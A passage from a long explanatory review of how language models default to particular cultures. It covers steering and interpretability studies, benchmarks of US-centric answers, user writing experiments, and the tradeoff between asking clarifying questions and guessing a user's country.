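That information was often out of date. When the prompt gave no year, the models' descriptions of a country tended to match surveys from several years before the latest one. When Daryani and colleagues asked about particular years, the models captured only part of the change, and they sometimes described change in countries where there had been little. They rarely reproduced reversals, such as a society becoming more traditional after a period of becoming less so.

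The study was about values, but customs change too. In France, for instance, greeting someone with four kisses is more common among older people. A model that relies on outdated information about a country may recommend a greeting that many younger people there no longer use.

### More local answers, and more alike

The drawbacks of naming a place depend on what the user wants. Naming one has almost no drawback when the user asks for the emergency number, because they need a single fact. The drawbacks appear mainly in stories, recipes and other writing where many different answers would be good.

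Veselovsky and colleagues gave five of their models 24 writing tasks, such as a bedtime story, a recipe for a local dish and a description of an invented holiday. Each model did every task 30 times in each language, with and without the country named. They measured how similar the 30 results were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Naming the country raised the average similarity in every model. In the smaller Gemma 2, for example, it rose from 0.337 to 0.368. GPT-4o's increase, from 0.317 to 0.324, was small enough to be due to chance.

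These changes are modest, and some of the increase is what the user asked for. Thirty recipes for a local dish should be more alike if they must all be Turkish. It would be more worrying if 30 bedtime stories for Turkish children all had the same plot, but the averages do not distinguish the two cases.

GPT-4o then compared pairs of texts by the smaller Gemma 2 and judged which relied more on stereotypes. It picked the text written with the country named in 13% to 40% of comparisons, depending on the language, and the text written without it in about 1%. The highest figure was for the United States, so the problem also affects countries with plenty of training text.

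The same judge also rated the texts that named a country as more faithful to its culture, preferring them in 15% to 27% of comparisons, against 3% to 12% for the others. The two results are compatible. A story about a boy and his kite that could happen anywhere contains few details that could be stereotyped or accurate, and adding local details makes both stereotypes and accurate details more likely. The researchers did not ask readers in Turkey or Bangladesh, so it is unknown whether they would agree with GPT-4o. The researchers also found that the model's writing was less repetitive when they used a steering vector, which shifts the model's internal activations towards a culture, than when they named the country.

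In a larger study, *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) examined what the local details consist of. They asked five models for children's stories on 125 topics, each for a child of one of 193 nationalities, and generated 120,625 stories with each model. They distinguish two ways to make a story local. A writer can keep the plot and swap the details, so that Mark buys a sandwich after baseball in one version and Biren buys a samosa after cricket in the other. The setting can also shape the plot, as when a driver in Mumbai turns back through heavy traffic to return a passenger's bag.

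To find out which the models were doing, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the nationality from the story. They then removed the words most strongly associated with each country until the classifier could no longer tell the stories apart. Removing 9% to 17% of the vocabulary was enough. The remaining text shared more long sequences of words across nationalities than the original stories did, which suggests that the models often reused a plot and changed the names, food and places.

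Swapping details is sometimes appropriate, as in a maths problem, where the story only has to be familiar, but it is a weaker response to a request for a story from a particular culture. The method compares wording, so it could miss differences between plots told in similar phrases. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1, are older than current ones and may be more formulaic.

Bhatt and colleagues also compared the words that marked each country with stereotypes that people had rated for offensiveness. For 19 countries, these words were offensive on average. Most of these countries are in Africa and West Asia, and their main languages tend to have little digital text. The people who most need to name their country to get a local answer may therefore also be the most likely to get an insulting one.

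Another risk of supplying more context is that it may be wrong. *The Culture Within* sometimes gave the models a false norm, and they were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to resist it when it concerned an English-speaking country. Models are thus less likely to correct someone who repeats a mistaken travel tip about a non-English-speaking country.

Stereotypes can also produce an answer that looks right. In the taarof scenes, GPT-4o followed the custom 43.6% of the time when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when it was a man. Some research suggests Iranians use more taarof with women, so part of the difference could be realistic. But the models often gave reasons unrelated to taarof. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o refused, saying it was customary for the man to pay. Refusing was the expected response, but it would also have been expected between two men. Several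 non-Iranian participants gave the same reason for refusing.

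## Where the culture of an answer is set inside the model

GPT-4o gave orange as the color of a pumpkin when answering in Japanese, but gave green when the question named Japan. The model must therefore contain both answers, and some step between the question and the reply determines which one it gives. Researchers look for that step in the numbers a model computes before it outputs a word. OpenAI does not publish these numbers for GPT-4o, so most of this work uses smaller models that anyone can download.

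### Layers, activations and three methods

A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list then passes through a series of *layers*. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has 42. Each layer calculates an adjustment from the lists for this token and the earlier ones, then adds it:

list after the layer = list before the layer + adjustment

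After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list of numbers into probabilities for the next token. The numbers in each token's list are called *activations*, and they change with every prompt, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training.

Each layer has two main parts, attention and the MLP. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so "Turkey" at the start of a prompt can affect a word at the end. The MLP processes each token separately and seems to do much of the factual recall.

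Researchers use three main methods to study activations:

- A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to predict something, such as a country, from activations. If it succeeds on new text, the activations contain information about the country.
- *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another, to see whether the answer changes.
- *Steering* adds a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the activations while the model writes.

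A probe can detect information in a model's activations, but it doesn't change the model's calculation, so it cannot show whether the model uses that information. Patching and steering change the calculation and can show that an activation affects the answer.

### Copying an activation into another prompt

Veselovsky and colleagues used patching on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In their example, an English prompt lists the options for a common name here as "(1) George, (2) Sergey", and the model picks George. A second prompt is a Russian translation with the options labelled A and B. They copied the activation at the end of the Russian prompt into the same place in the English run, one layer at a time.

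Copying the activation from the Russian prompt into the English prompt at an early layer left the answer at "1", because later layers overwrote the copy with information from the English prompt. When the activation was copied at a late layer, the model printed a letter, so the activation already contained a finished answer to the Russian prompt. Copying between about layer 23 and layer 30 made the model more likely to answer "2", the English prompt's number for Sergey. In these layers, the activation seems to carry a preference for the Russian option but not yet its label.

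The same layers mattered when the researchers copied activations from a prompt that named the country into one that did not. The effect was stronger than with language alone, which fits the earlier finding that language is a weaker cue than a country's name.

Both prompts in the example list the names in the same order, so the activation might encode "the second option" rather than "the Russian option". Steering makes that explanation less likely because a steering vector is an average over many questions.

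### Adding a country to the activations

To make a vector for Turkey, Veselovsky and colleagues ran questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". They recorded the activations at the last token and subtracted one average from the other:

steering vector = average activation with the country named − average activation without it

They then added the vector at one layer while the model wrote its answer:

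new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

The number α sets the strength of the vector. Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 1) across questions that name Turkey and (2, 1) across questions that don't. The vector is the difference, (3, 0). Adding α times the vector to an activation of (1, 4) gives (4, 4) if α is 1 and (7, 4) if α is 2. Averaging removes most of what is particular to each question and leaves what naming Turkey changes.

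The method does not require a country's name. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a vector for a value from the difference between the averages for opposite responses to the same dilemmas, none of which mentions a country.

In Gemma, adding a country's vector at any layer from about 19 to 28 produced more local answers, while subtracting it moved answers towards American ones. Vectors made from English prompts also worked in other languages.

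The vectors transferred less evenly between topics. A vector made only from questions about first names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 67%. On questions about food, drink, traditions and laws, it raised the share from 56% to 64%. On CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge, the share rose only from 75% to 77%. Guessing someone's city from their country is much like guessing their name, so the smaller gains are a better guide to the vector's effect on everyday conventions.

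One of the two options was always American, so a vector that meant only "not American" would also have scored well. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the five-option questions. The table shows how often the steered model gave the local answer. It also shows how much of the gap steering closed between not naming the country and naming it. The last column gives the results for an average of the other four countries' vectors.

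| Country | Local answers, own vector | Gap closed, own vector | Gap closed, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 72% | 68% | 27% |
| France | 31% | 12% | 9% |
| Russia | 54% | 41% | 44% |
| Turkey | 53% | 43% | 28% |
| United States | 60% | 60% | 24% |

For every country, steering was less effective than naming the country, and it barely worked for France. The reported results use the layer and strength that worked best for each country, so they probably overstate how well steering works.

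The result for the average vector is more surprising, because that vector contains nothing specific to the country. It may mean something like "answer for the place this language suggests", but the evidence is mixed. Adding it to English prompts produced more American answers, which a vector meaning "not American" should not do. In the two-option test, however, subtracting it was the best way to get American answers.

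### Whether steered writing keeps its variety

Veselovsky and colleagues also steered Gemma on their 24 writing tasks. On the same scale as before, average similarity across five languages was 0.331 with no country named, 0.372 with the country named and 0.338 with steering. Steering therefore reduced variety less than a fifth as much as naming the country did.

Part of the reason may be that steering changes less, since a vector with little effect would also leave variety untouched. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the steered texts as more faithful to the culture than texts produced by naming the country, except in Turkish. It also rated them as less stereotyped, except in French. Most of these differences were within the margins of error. The clear ones were faithfulness in Bengali and stereotyping in English.

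A vector can also steer the model towards a neighbouring culture. When the researchers asked for a local recipe and steered towards Turkey, Gemma gave muhammara, which it described as a Syrian dip. When they asked for a traditional dance and steered towards Bangladesh, it described Bharatanatyam, from Tamil Nadu in southern India. Steering towards France worked better for these requests, producing the cancan and a cassoulet from Toulouse.

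### Features for tea and olive oil

A steering vector made by subtracting averages is hard to interpret, because each of its thousands of numbers may reflect many things at once. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), Khanuja, Liu and colleagues built vectors from parts that people can inspect.

They first checked whether activations contain information about countries. They collected 4,334 statements about 22 countries, about half from web text and half written by GPT-4.1, and removed country names. They then used a probe on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to identify the country each statement described. The probe scored 53.2% on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every country equal weight, compared with about 4.5% for chance. The score was above 30% at every layer and tended to rise in later ones. Mistakes often involved neighbouring countries, and some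 statements, such as one about the popularity of tea, fit several countries.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of *features*. As *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains, there are many more features than numbers in the activation, but training allows only a few to be active at once. This makes it easier to work out what each feature responds to.

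Khanuja and colleagues chose the features that matter for culture by calculating mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activity reveals about the country a statement is about. In their invented example, a baseball feature is informative because it is active only in statements about the United States, unlike a breakfast feature, which is equally active for every country.

Some of the real features reflect geography and farming. One responds to olives and olive oil and is active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Another responds to tea and is active for 18 of the 22 countries. Features in early layers tend to detect words such as "Indian", while later ones respond to cuisines or institutions. The features most distinctive of Russia concern sanctions and international relations rather than food or customs.

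Averaging the chosen features over a country's statements gives a profile of that country. To measure defaults, the researchers gave Gemma creative writing tasks that named no country, such as a story about a boy and his kite. They then found the country profile that best matched the features active in each reply. The best match was the United States for 33.1% of replies and the United Kingdom for 26.9%.

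These figures measure resemblance, so they do not show that Gemma assumed an American or British user in 60% of cases. In the researchers' invented example, "a warm cup of tea" matches the British profile at 0.96, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the Japanese one at −0.28. A reply that mentions tea can count as British without following any British convention. All the tasks were in English, and every reply has a closest country even if its content is not tied to any place.

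Khanuja and colleagues steered the model toward a target country by subtracting the average profile of the other 21 countries from the target country's profile, converting the result back into activations and adding it at every layer. Two language models compared the steered texts with texts from prompts that named the country. Steering won 48% of comparisons and lost 24% on faithfulness to the culture, and won 53% and lost 17% on the rarity of the customs mentioned. Steering and naming the country together worked better than either method alone, winning 55% of comparisons with naming alone on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

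The replies also became less concentrated on a few countries. On an index where 0 means an equal share for all 22 countries, the score was 0.333 with no country named, 0.115 with the country named and 0.051 with steering. Some of the drop with steering is expected, because the researchers used the same features to steer the model and to measure the result.

The judges' comparisons have a similar weakness. For each country, the researchers chose the lowest steering strength that kept the text fluent and scored better on culture than naming the country. That choice favours steering in the later comparison. Rarity is also a doubtful goal for everyday questions, since someone who asks what to bring to dinner usually wants to know the ordinary custom.

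Results varied widely between countries. Steering won 19 of 25 faithfulness comparisons for Thailand and lost 3, but for Egypt it won 5 and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5, so the vector seems to have added Egyptian detail without reliably identifying the country.

### From a region to a country

In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to follow a model's computation layer by layer. They trained a second language model, the decoder, to answer questions about activations in ordinary sentences. They could then ask it what the first model's activations represented at each layer.

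One question was about popular snacks at shopping malls in South Korea, and Llama answered *hotteok*, a filled pancake. The decoder's output referred to the cultural significance of a snack at layer 8, Japan from layer 10 to layer 14, Korean snacks at layer 18, and *hotteok* at layer 22.

Yu and colleagues found that the topic tended to appear first, then the culture, then the answer, across thousands of questions about ten cultures and in three models with up to about 8 billion parameters. A broad region often appeared before the country, for example North Africa before Algeria or the Middle East before Iran. In Llama, the right culture first appeared on average at layer 12.8 for China and 13.2 for the United States, but only at 18.4 for Azerbaijan and 21.9 for Algeria.

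The decoder's most common wrong answer for Llama was Japan, whatever country the question was about. For a small Gemma 3 model, it was usually the United States. The researchers interpret these as defaults specific to each model. The Llama result also matches Japan's prominence in models' written answers.

But the questions named or clearly pointed to a culture, so they do not test what a model assumes when the place is missing. The wrong answers may also come from the decoder. For a model from the French company Mistral, the most common wrong culture was usually "Inuit", and "Maasai" was common for Gemma. Neither is a likely default for questions about school meals or sport in Spain. The decoder is itself a language model, and when an activation contains little information about culture, it may name a culture that it tends to produce anyway. Feeding it random numbers and counting the cultures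 it names would help to show whether the wrong answers come from the decoder or from the model being studied.

Yu and colleagues checked that the decoder uses the activations. From layer 6 onwards, its descriptions were closer to the model's later explanation of its answer than descriptions decoded from unrelated science questions were. This is better evidence for the general order of topic, then culture, then answer than for any particular wrong culture that appears in a description.

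### When a false statement overrides the country

*The Culture Within* tested what happens when a prompt supplies different kinds of information about a culture. Its 9,261 scenarios draw on profiles of 75 countries. In one, a colleague has just presented a project plan with several errors, and the question is how to give feedback. The prompt could add any of these:

- the country, which is Thailand
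- a value, that avoiding offence to others is important
- the true norm, that people generally avoid criticising others directly
- a false norm, that people generally give direct criticism

The table shows how often three models' written advice matched the documented norm.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
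| Value | 64.3% | 60.8% | 75.1% |
| True norm | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

The figures for values cover only the 3,495 scenarios that had a value. On those scenarios, naming the country did about as well as stating the value, or better.

The lead of 22 to 26 points described earlier is that of five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) over the other 70 countries. Naming the country alone reduced the lead to 7 to 9 points.

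The researchers also compared the models' activations at the start of the answer, with and without the country named. In all three models, naming the United States changed the activations less than naming any other country. The more naming a country changed the activations, the more it tended to improve the advice, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. This fits the idea of a group weight, because a cue for a group changes little when that group already has most of the weight. The default was not equally close to all English-speaking countries, since naming New Zealand produced only the 31st smallest change in Gemma.

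To find out why a false norm worsens answers so much, the researchers blocked Llama's and Gemma's attention to the false sentence from positions after the end of the user's message. The share of good answers rose from 18% to 58% in Llama and from 14% to 67% in Gemma, almost exactly the same as when the sentence was absent. Blocking attention only at layers 12 to 15 in Llama, or 18 to 23 in Gemma, produced most of the same improvement. The models read true norms at the same depth as false ones.

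*The Culture Within* concludes that the fault lies "in arbitration and not in knowledge", meaning in how a model weighs a statement against what it has learned. In scenarios that Llama answered correctly when given only the country, the false norm cut its success rate to 26%, and blocking the norm brought it back up to 89%. In scenarios that Llama had answered wrongly, blocking the norm raised the rate only from 7% to 14%.

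Part of this result follows from the design. The researchers chose scenarios that a model got right without the false sentence, then removed the sentence's influence, so most of the right answers should return. A sentence in a prompt also does not change a model's parameters, so it could not have erased the knowledge. It is more informative that the false norm needs only a few layers to take effect, and that true norms pass through the same layers.

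Further training supports the distinction between knowing a norm and using that knowledge. When the researchers trained the models on good answers to prompts that named only the country, the models gave better advice on such prompts but became even more likely to follow false norms. Adding examples that corrected false norms raised the models' success rate against them to 85–93%, even for countries absent from the training. When given only the country, the models still matched the norm less than 79% of the time, so missing knowledge was also a limit.

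### Knowledge that is present but unused

Models give the local answer when the prompt names the country, and this is still the simplest and strongest evidence that they contain unused knowledge. Probes add less evidence than they seem to, because a probe may identify Canada from a statement about maple syrup without showing that Canadian conventions affect the model's answer to a question about dinner.

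In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that models use the cultural information they hold. They looked for neurons, the individual numbers inside a layer's calculation, that help produce right answers about food, work and sport in different countries. To exclude neurons that only respond to country names, they used reading questions whose answer is a country mentioned in the text. They then suppressed the remaining neurons, less than 1% of the total, in six open models. Scores on cultural tests fell by up to 30%, including on topics not used in the search, while scores on general language tests were largely unaffected. The models therefore rely on these neurons, but the neurons may help them recall a custom rather than choose whose custom to give.

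Studies also disagree about which layers hold cultural information. The neurons Yamamoto and colleagues identified are mainly in early to middle layers, while *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) places culture-specific neurons mainly in upper layers. Khanuja and colleagues could identify countries at every layer. The studies probably disagree partly because they measure different things, since recognising a country, recalling its custom and choosing an answer can happen at different layers.

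Steering may not easily release unused knowledge in most models. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, tested steering on several models, including a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, with multiple-choice and short-answer questions about everyday life. The best gain for any locale was about 1.5 percentage points, and some settings made the answers worse. The best layer to steer also changed with the task and the wording of the prompt.

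That test used vectors for languages rather than countries, so Mexico and Spain shared one. Many of its questions also named the place already, such as one about amusement park snacks in Azerbaijan, which left less for steering to add. The test is therefore weak evidence against country vectors, but it shows that a vector related to a culture will not reliably improve answers about that culture.

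Nearly all of these studies used open models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, and leading models may behave differently. In Miao and colleagues' test of measurement units, the smallest Gemma 4 model rarely connected a user's country to a unit in its written reasoning, while the largest usually did. Larger models that reason before answering may therefore be less likely to leave what they know about a culture unused.

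Steering also does not identify which culture an underspecified question assumes. Someone still has to choose the Turkish vector, and a service that knows its user is in Turkey can put that in the prompt instead. The average vector avoids this choice by relying on the language of the question, but a model cannot determine from Spanish alone whether to answer for Mexico or Spain.

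## Effects on people whose customs are not the default

A wrong default harms a user only if the user gets an answer meant for another place, fails to notice, and loses something by acting on it. The studies that measure whether users get such answers do not measure what they lose, so much of the harm is still inferred.

### How often answers assume the United States

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models assume a United States context without stating it when they answer real people's questions. The 3,077 English questions came from three public collections of chatbot conversations and from a survey in which about 1,000 people donated their prompts. They date from 2023 to 2025 and cover sensitive subjects such as health, money, law and religion.

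A reply failed if the question gave no sign of the user's country and the reply presented American agencies, laws, insurance schemes or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere. For example, when a user asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, one model listed the US tax service, the Department of Agriculture and the federal jobs website. A reply passed if it clearly warned that the information was American.

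The table shows the share of replies that failed. Analytical questions ask for advice, comparison or judgment.

| Model | Factual, no web search | Factual, with search | Analytical, no web search | Analytical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0% | not tested | 10.2% | not tested |

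Web search lowered the rate for Gemini but roughly doubled it for Claude. English searches may return many American pages, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

These rates include many questions with the same answer everywhere, such as which foods are high in protein, so the rate is probably higher among questions whose answers depend on the country. It was higher in Wang and Suresh's audit, where every prompt was about law or public services.

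The exact figures are uncertain because people disagree about what counts as assuming the United States. Agreement between the two human annotators was 0.28 at first and only 0.40 after they discussed their differences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated judge matched the final human labels on 83% of 31 examples. Ceron and colleagues also did not know where the users lived, so some of the replies counted as failures went to Americans, for whom they were right.

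A default can also affect people who never use a model. For *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), Qadri, Davani and colleagues collected 280 answers to prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" Eight of 22 world regions never appeared in the answers, including the Caribbean and West, East and Central Africa. London was the only northern European city recommended. A hotel owner in Accra could lose customers because of such omissions, but the study did not track bookings, and the models it tested are now old.

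### Suggestions that change what people write

The best-known experiment on users' behaviour is by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with one key.

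The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Accepted suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' texts and 42% of the Americans'.

With suggestions, the average similarity in meaning between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. Some of that rise would happen with any tool that offers everyone the same phrases, and texts also became more alike within each country. To see which way the writing moved, the researchers compared aided texts from one country with unaided texts from the other. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small, and part of the difference between them may come from the Indian writers' heavier use of suggestions.

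The change extended beyond food and festivals to emails requesting leave. A simple classifier correctly identified the country of origin for 83% of unaided requests, but only 60% of those written with suggestions. This result is imprecise because it is based on 53 unaided and 65 aided emails.

The effect on customs is clearest in how Indian participants described their own. One who wrote about Diwali unaided mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, writing with AI suggestions, described family gatherings, gifts and "a time filled with happiness and warmth". An unaided account of biryani specified the Malabar style, nutmeg and a date chutney, while an aided one praised its "rich flavors and spices". A reader would learn less about what people do from the aided versions, though nothing in them is false. The researchers give examples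 of this loss but do not count how often it happened.

There is only weak evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Sushi appeared in three aided Indian essays and no unaided ones. Indian public figures were the subject of 13 of 24 unaided essays and 16 of 36 aided ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Later experiments

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of the earlier study's design with 149 people and again found that Indians relied more on AI suggestions than Americans did. AI text made up 44% of the Indians' essays and 18% of the Americans'. The study did not test the earlier finding that Indian writing became more American.

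*Fluent but Foreign* (2025) tested whether a model built in India would do better. In the study, 115 Indians wrote about the same kinds of topic unaided, with GPT-4o, or with one of two versions of Sarvam-M, the Indian model. Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali as the festival, but 92% of its first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, the model suggested a barbecue, a common way to celebrate Independence Day in the United States.

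Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian, but its descriptions stayed generic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". The unaided and GPT-4o groups had 24 and 36 people, the same sizes as the Indian groups in the first experiment. They may be the same people, which would make this an extension of that experiment rather than an independent replication.

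In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied more directly how much people soften a difficult message to a boss. In their experiment, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails in their own language. They wrote the first unaided. For the other two, they could edit an AI draft, which was direct in one case and indirect in the other. The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and other softening phrases per 100 words.

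When writing unaided, the Japanese participants used more of these phrases than the Americans. With the direct draft, the Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer per 100 words than in their own emails, while the Americans used 0.5 fewer. With the indirect draft, the Americans used 4.9 more and the Japanese participants 0.2 more. The indirect draft changed the Americans' emails just as strongly as the direct draft changed the Japanese participants' emails, so the effect isn't specific to American defaults.

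People given a mismatched draft shifted more in part because they started further from its style. Draft text made up at least 87% of the final emails on average, so most people ended up close to the draft's style wherever they started. The effect is also probably smaller at work than in the experiment. The researchers chose the drafts that differed most in style, and they left out people who did not ask for both drafts, including 36% of the Americans. They also found that models write much more indirectly when prompted in Japanese, so an employee in Tokyo would usually get a more suitable draft than the direct one in the test.

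### What users report

Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) reports a survey of 81 people from more than 22 countries. Of the respondents, 63% said AI had violated their cultural norms at least once, and 38% rated its understanding of their culture below 5 out of 10. About 90% of those whose main language is not English said they switch to another language when using AI, mostly English, and mainly because they expect better answers.

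One respondent in Egypt asked in English what a wedding costs on average and got figures unrelated to local prices. Another, asking in the Kajkavian dialect of Croatian, could not find out whether the number 11 tram was running, although similar questions in English about Toronto's transit lines worked even when they used the lines' nicknames.

These percentages do not describe AI users in general. Cohere recruited volunteers through social media and research communities. Half of them work in technology, and 85% use AI at least daily. People with a complaint may have been more likely to answer. Cohere also sells language models, which gives it an interest in the subject.

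Smaller academic studies report similar complaints. *AI Ethics and Social Norms* (2025) quotes an interviewee who said that ChatGPT "often defaults to U.S.-centric data", though some regular users found it largely neutral. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) describes Korean users who noticed ChatGPT addressing them in informal speech and looked for ways to keep it formal.

Even people new to a language model can notice when its advice doesn't fit their customs. Nearly all the participants in workshops described in *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) were new to ChatGPT. When one asked about menstrual pain, ChatGPT's suggestions included lying under a tree. Women there have no private outdoor space, and lying outside would conflict with local ideas of modesty.

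All of this evidence comes from people who noticed something wrong. Someone who mistakes another country's rule for their own country's doesn't know there is an error to report, so surveys can undercount the errors most likely to do damage.

### From a wrong answer to a loss

None of these studies tracked how people were harmed by following another country's rule. Sakai and colleagues argue that an email with too few apologies can damage a working relationship in Japan, but no supervisor read the emails in their experiment.

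The same mistake can harm some people much more than others. For example, the usual American deadline for income tax returns is April 15. A Canadian who relied on it would file about two weeks early and lose nothing. A self-employed person in Britain, where the deadline for online returns is January 31, would be more than two months late and could face a penalty. Estimating harm from a rate such as Claude's 21% in *WILDSEEK* therefore requires knowing who asked, what they did next and which rule applied to them.

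### Generated text in later training data

Agarwal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop. People accept suggestions that lean towards Western customs and publish the results. Developers then train new models on that text, and the new models lean further the same way. The researchers measured how people used the suggestions, but they did not train a new model on the resulting text.

Parts of the loop already exist. Developers train some models, such as Olmo 3, directly on other models' answers, and sites full of machine translation supply much of the web text for some small locales. But adding generated text reduces a custom's share of the total text only if the generated text mentions the custom less often than the existing text does.

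In the dinner example, 5% of the original text follows C's custom of bringing fruit. A model that repeats the customs in proportion would leave that share unchanged on average, but at a temperature of 0.5, "fruit" appears in only 0.4% of answers. If the next model were trained on equal amounts of those answers and the original text, the share for fruit would fall to 2.7%. Repeating the process with the same mix would lower it to about 2.5%, where it would stay because people would still be writing about fruit in the other half. It would fall further if people wrote about the custom less often or more vaguely, as happened with some of the Indian descriptions.

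Cohere describes a second loop, in which people who get poor answers use AI less and so contribute fewer conversations to later training. Its survey does not test this. None of these user studies measured either loop for a real custom, which would require training successive models and checking how often each one gave that custom.

### Who can correct the default

A shared default keeps answers short, and it is right for everyone who lives where the model assumes. Even poorly matched suggestions saved time in the first writing experiment. Indian participants finished 35% faster with suggestions and Americans 30% faster, though the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. Participants also overruled the model, and no Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity it suggested.

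Users can also tell the model where they are. Khona (2025), in *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations*, collected 238 unedited prompts from 40 urban professionals in India. Some included phrases such as "in Mumbai" or "for Indian men", or gave amounts in lakhs and crores, the Indian terms for 100,000 and 10 million. Khona does not report how many prompts did this, and the participants had more practice than most people, since 85% used ChatGPT every day. Specifying a location is harder in a tool that only completes sentences, because the user has nowhere separate to give instructions.

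Users can correct a default most easily when they already know the custom. An Indian writer can tell that a suggestion about Diwali is vague. Someone who has just moved to Spain and asks how to register with a doctor has nothing to compare the answer with, and their language or name may lead the model to answer for the country they left. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026) cites research showing that migrants often struggle to understand how services work in their new country, and that migrant workers have used AI to navigate that country's healthcare system.

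People who live outside the main country of their language are at a different disadvantage. When someone in Kinshasa writes in French, an answer about France becomes more likely, so they have to name the DR Congo whenever the answer might differ there. Most people in Cohere's survey switched to English for better answers, but someone who speaks little English can't do that. For members of a smaller community, naming the country may only replace a foreign custom with one from another region of that country.

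Recent migrants and people who speak only a local language are probably the least able to correct a wrong default, but none of the studies compared how often different users catch one. Cohere and Khona both mainly reached people who use AI every day and are comfortable in English, so their results are least informative about these two groups.

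## Asking, guessing, listing or stating the assumption

People who don't know that an answer varies by place have no reason to name one, so the model or the service around it has to handle the missing information. It can ask for the place, infer it from cues, look it up in the user's account, list several customs, or answer for one place and name it. The best choice depends mainly on how likely a guess is to be wrong and how much a wrong answer would matter.

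### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule is to ask when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong answer > cost of asking

In an invented example, a model has a 30% chance of guessing the wrong country, and a clarifying question causes the user 1 unit of trouble in lost time and patience. A wrong tax deadline causes 10 units, so guessing causes 3 on average and the model should ask. A wrong greeting causes 2 units, so guessing causes only 0.6 on average, and the model should answer and mention which country the greeting is for. Asking is better when the chance of error is above 10% for the tax question and above 50% for the greeting.

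Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a more general version from decision theory:

value of a question = expected value of the best answer after the user replies − expected value of the best answer now

In the tax example, the reply removes an expected loss of 3 and asking adds a loss of 1, so asking reduces the expected loss by 2 overall. A question has no value if every reply would lead to the same answer. A model that has narrowed the user's location down to France or Spain can give 112 as the emergency number without asking which country it is, but it needs to ask before giving a tax deadline.

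The simple rule compares asking with guessing silently. If the reply names the country, some users will notice a mistake and correct it before it does harm. The table uses an assumed burden of 1 for a correction, the same as for answering a question.

| Question | Guess silently | Ask first | Name the country, half of users notice an error | Name the country, 90% notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax deadline | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.65 | 0.57 |
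| Greeting | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

For the tax question, stating the assumed country is better than asking the user for it if more than about three-quarters of users notice errors. Wang and Suresh recommend both approaches for questions about law and public services, but leave whether people notice to future research. They also cite a 2026 news report of accountants correcting AI advice that had applied American tax rules to Canadians, so some of these errors are already taking up people's time.

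### How often models ask

Clarifying questions are rare in model answers, even though many models can detect that a detail is missing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The missing detail was sometimes a place. For example, the date *MasterChef Junior* started in 2018 depends on whether the user means the American or the British broadcast.

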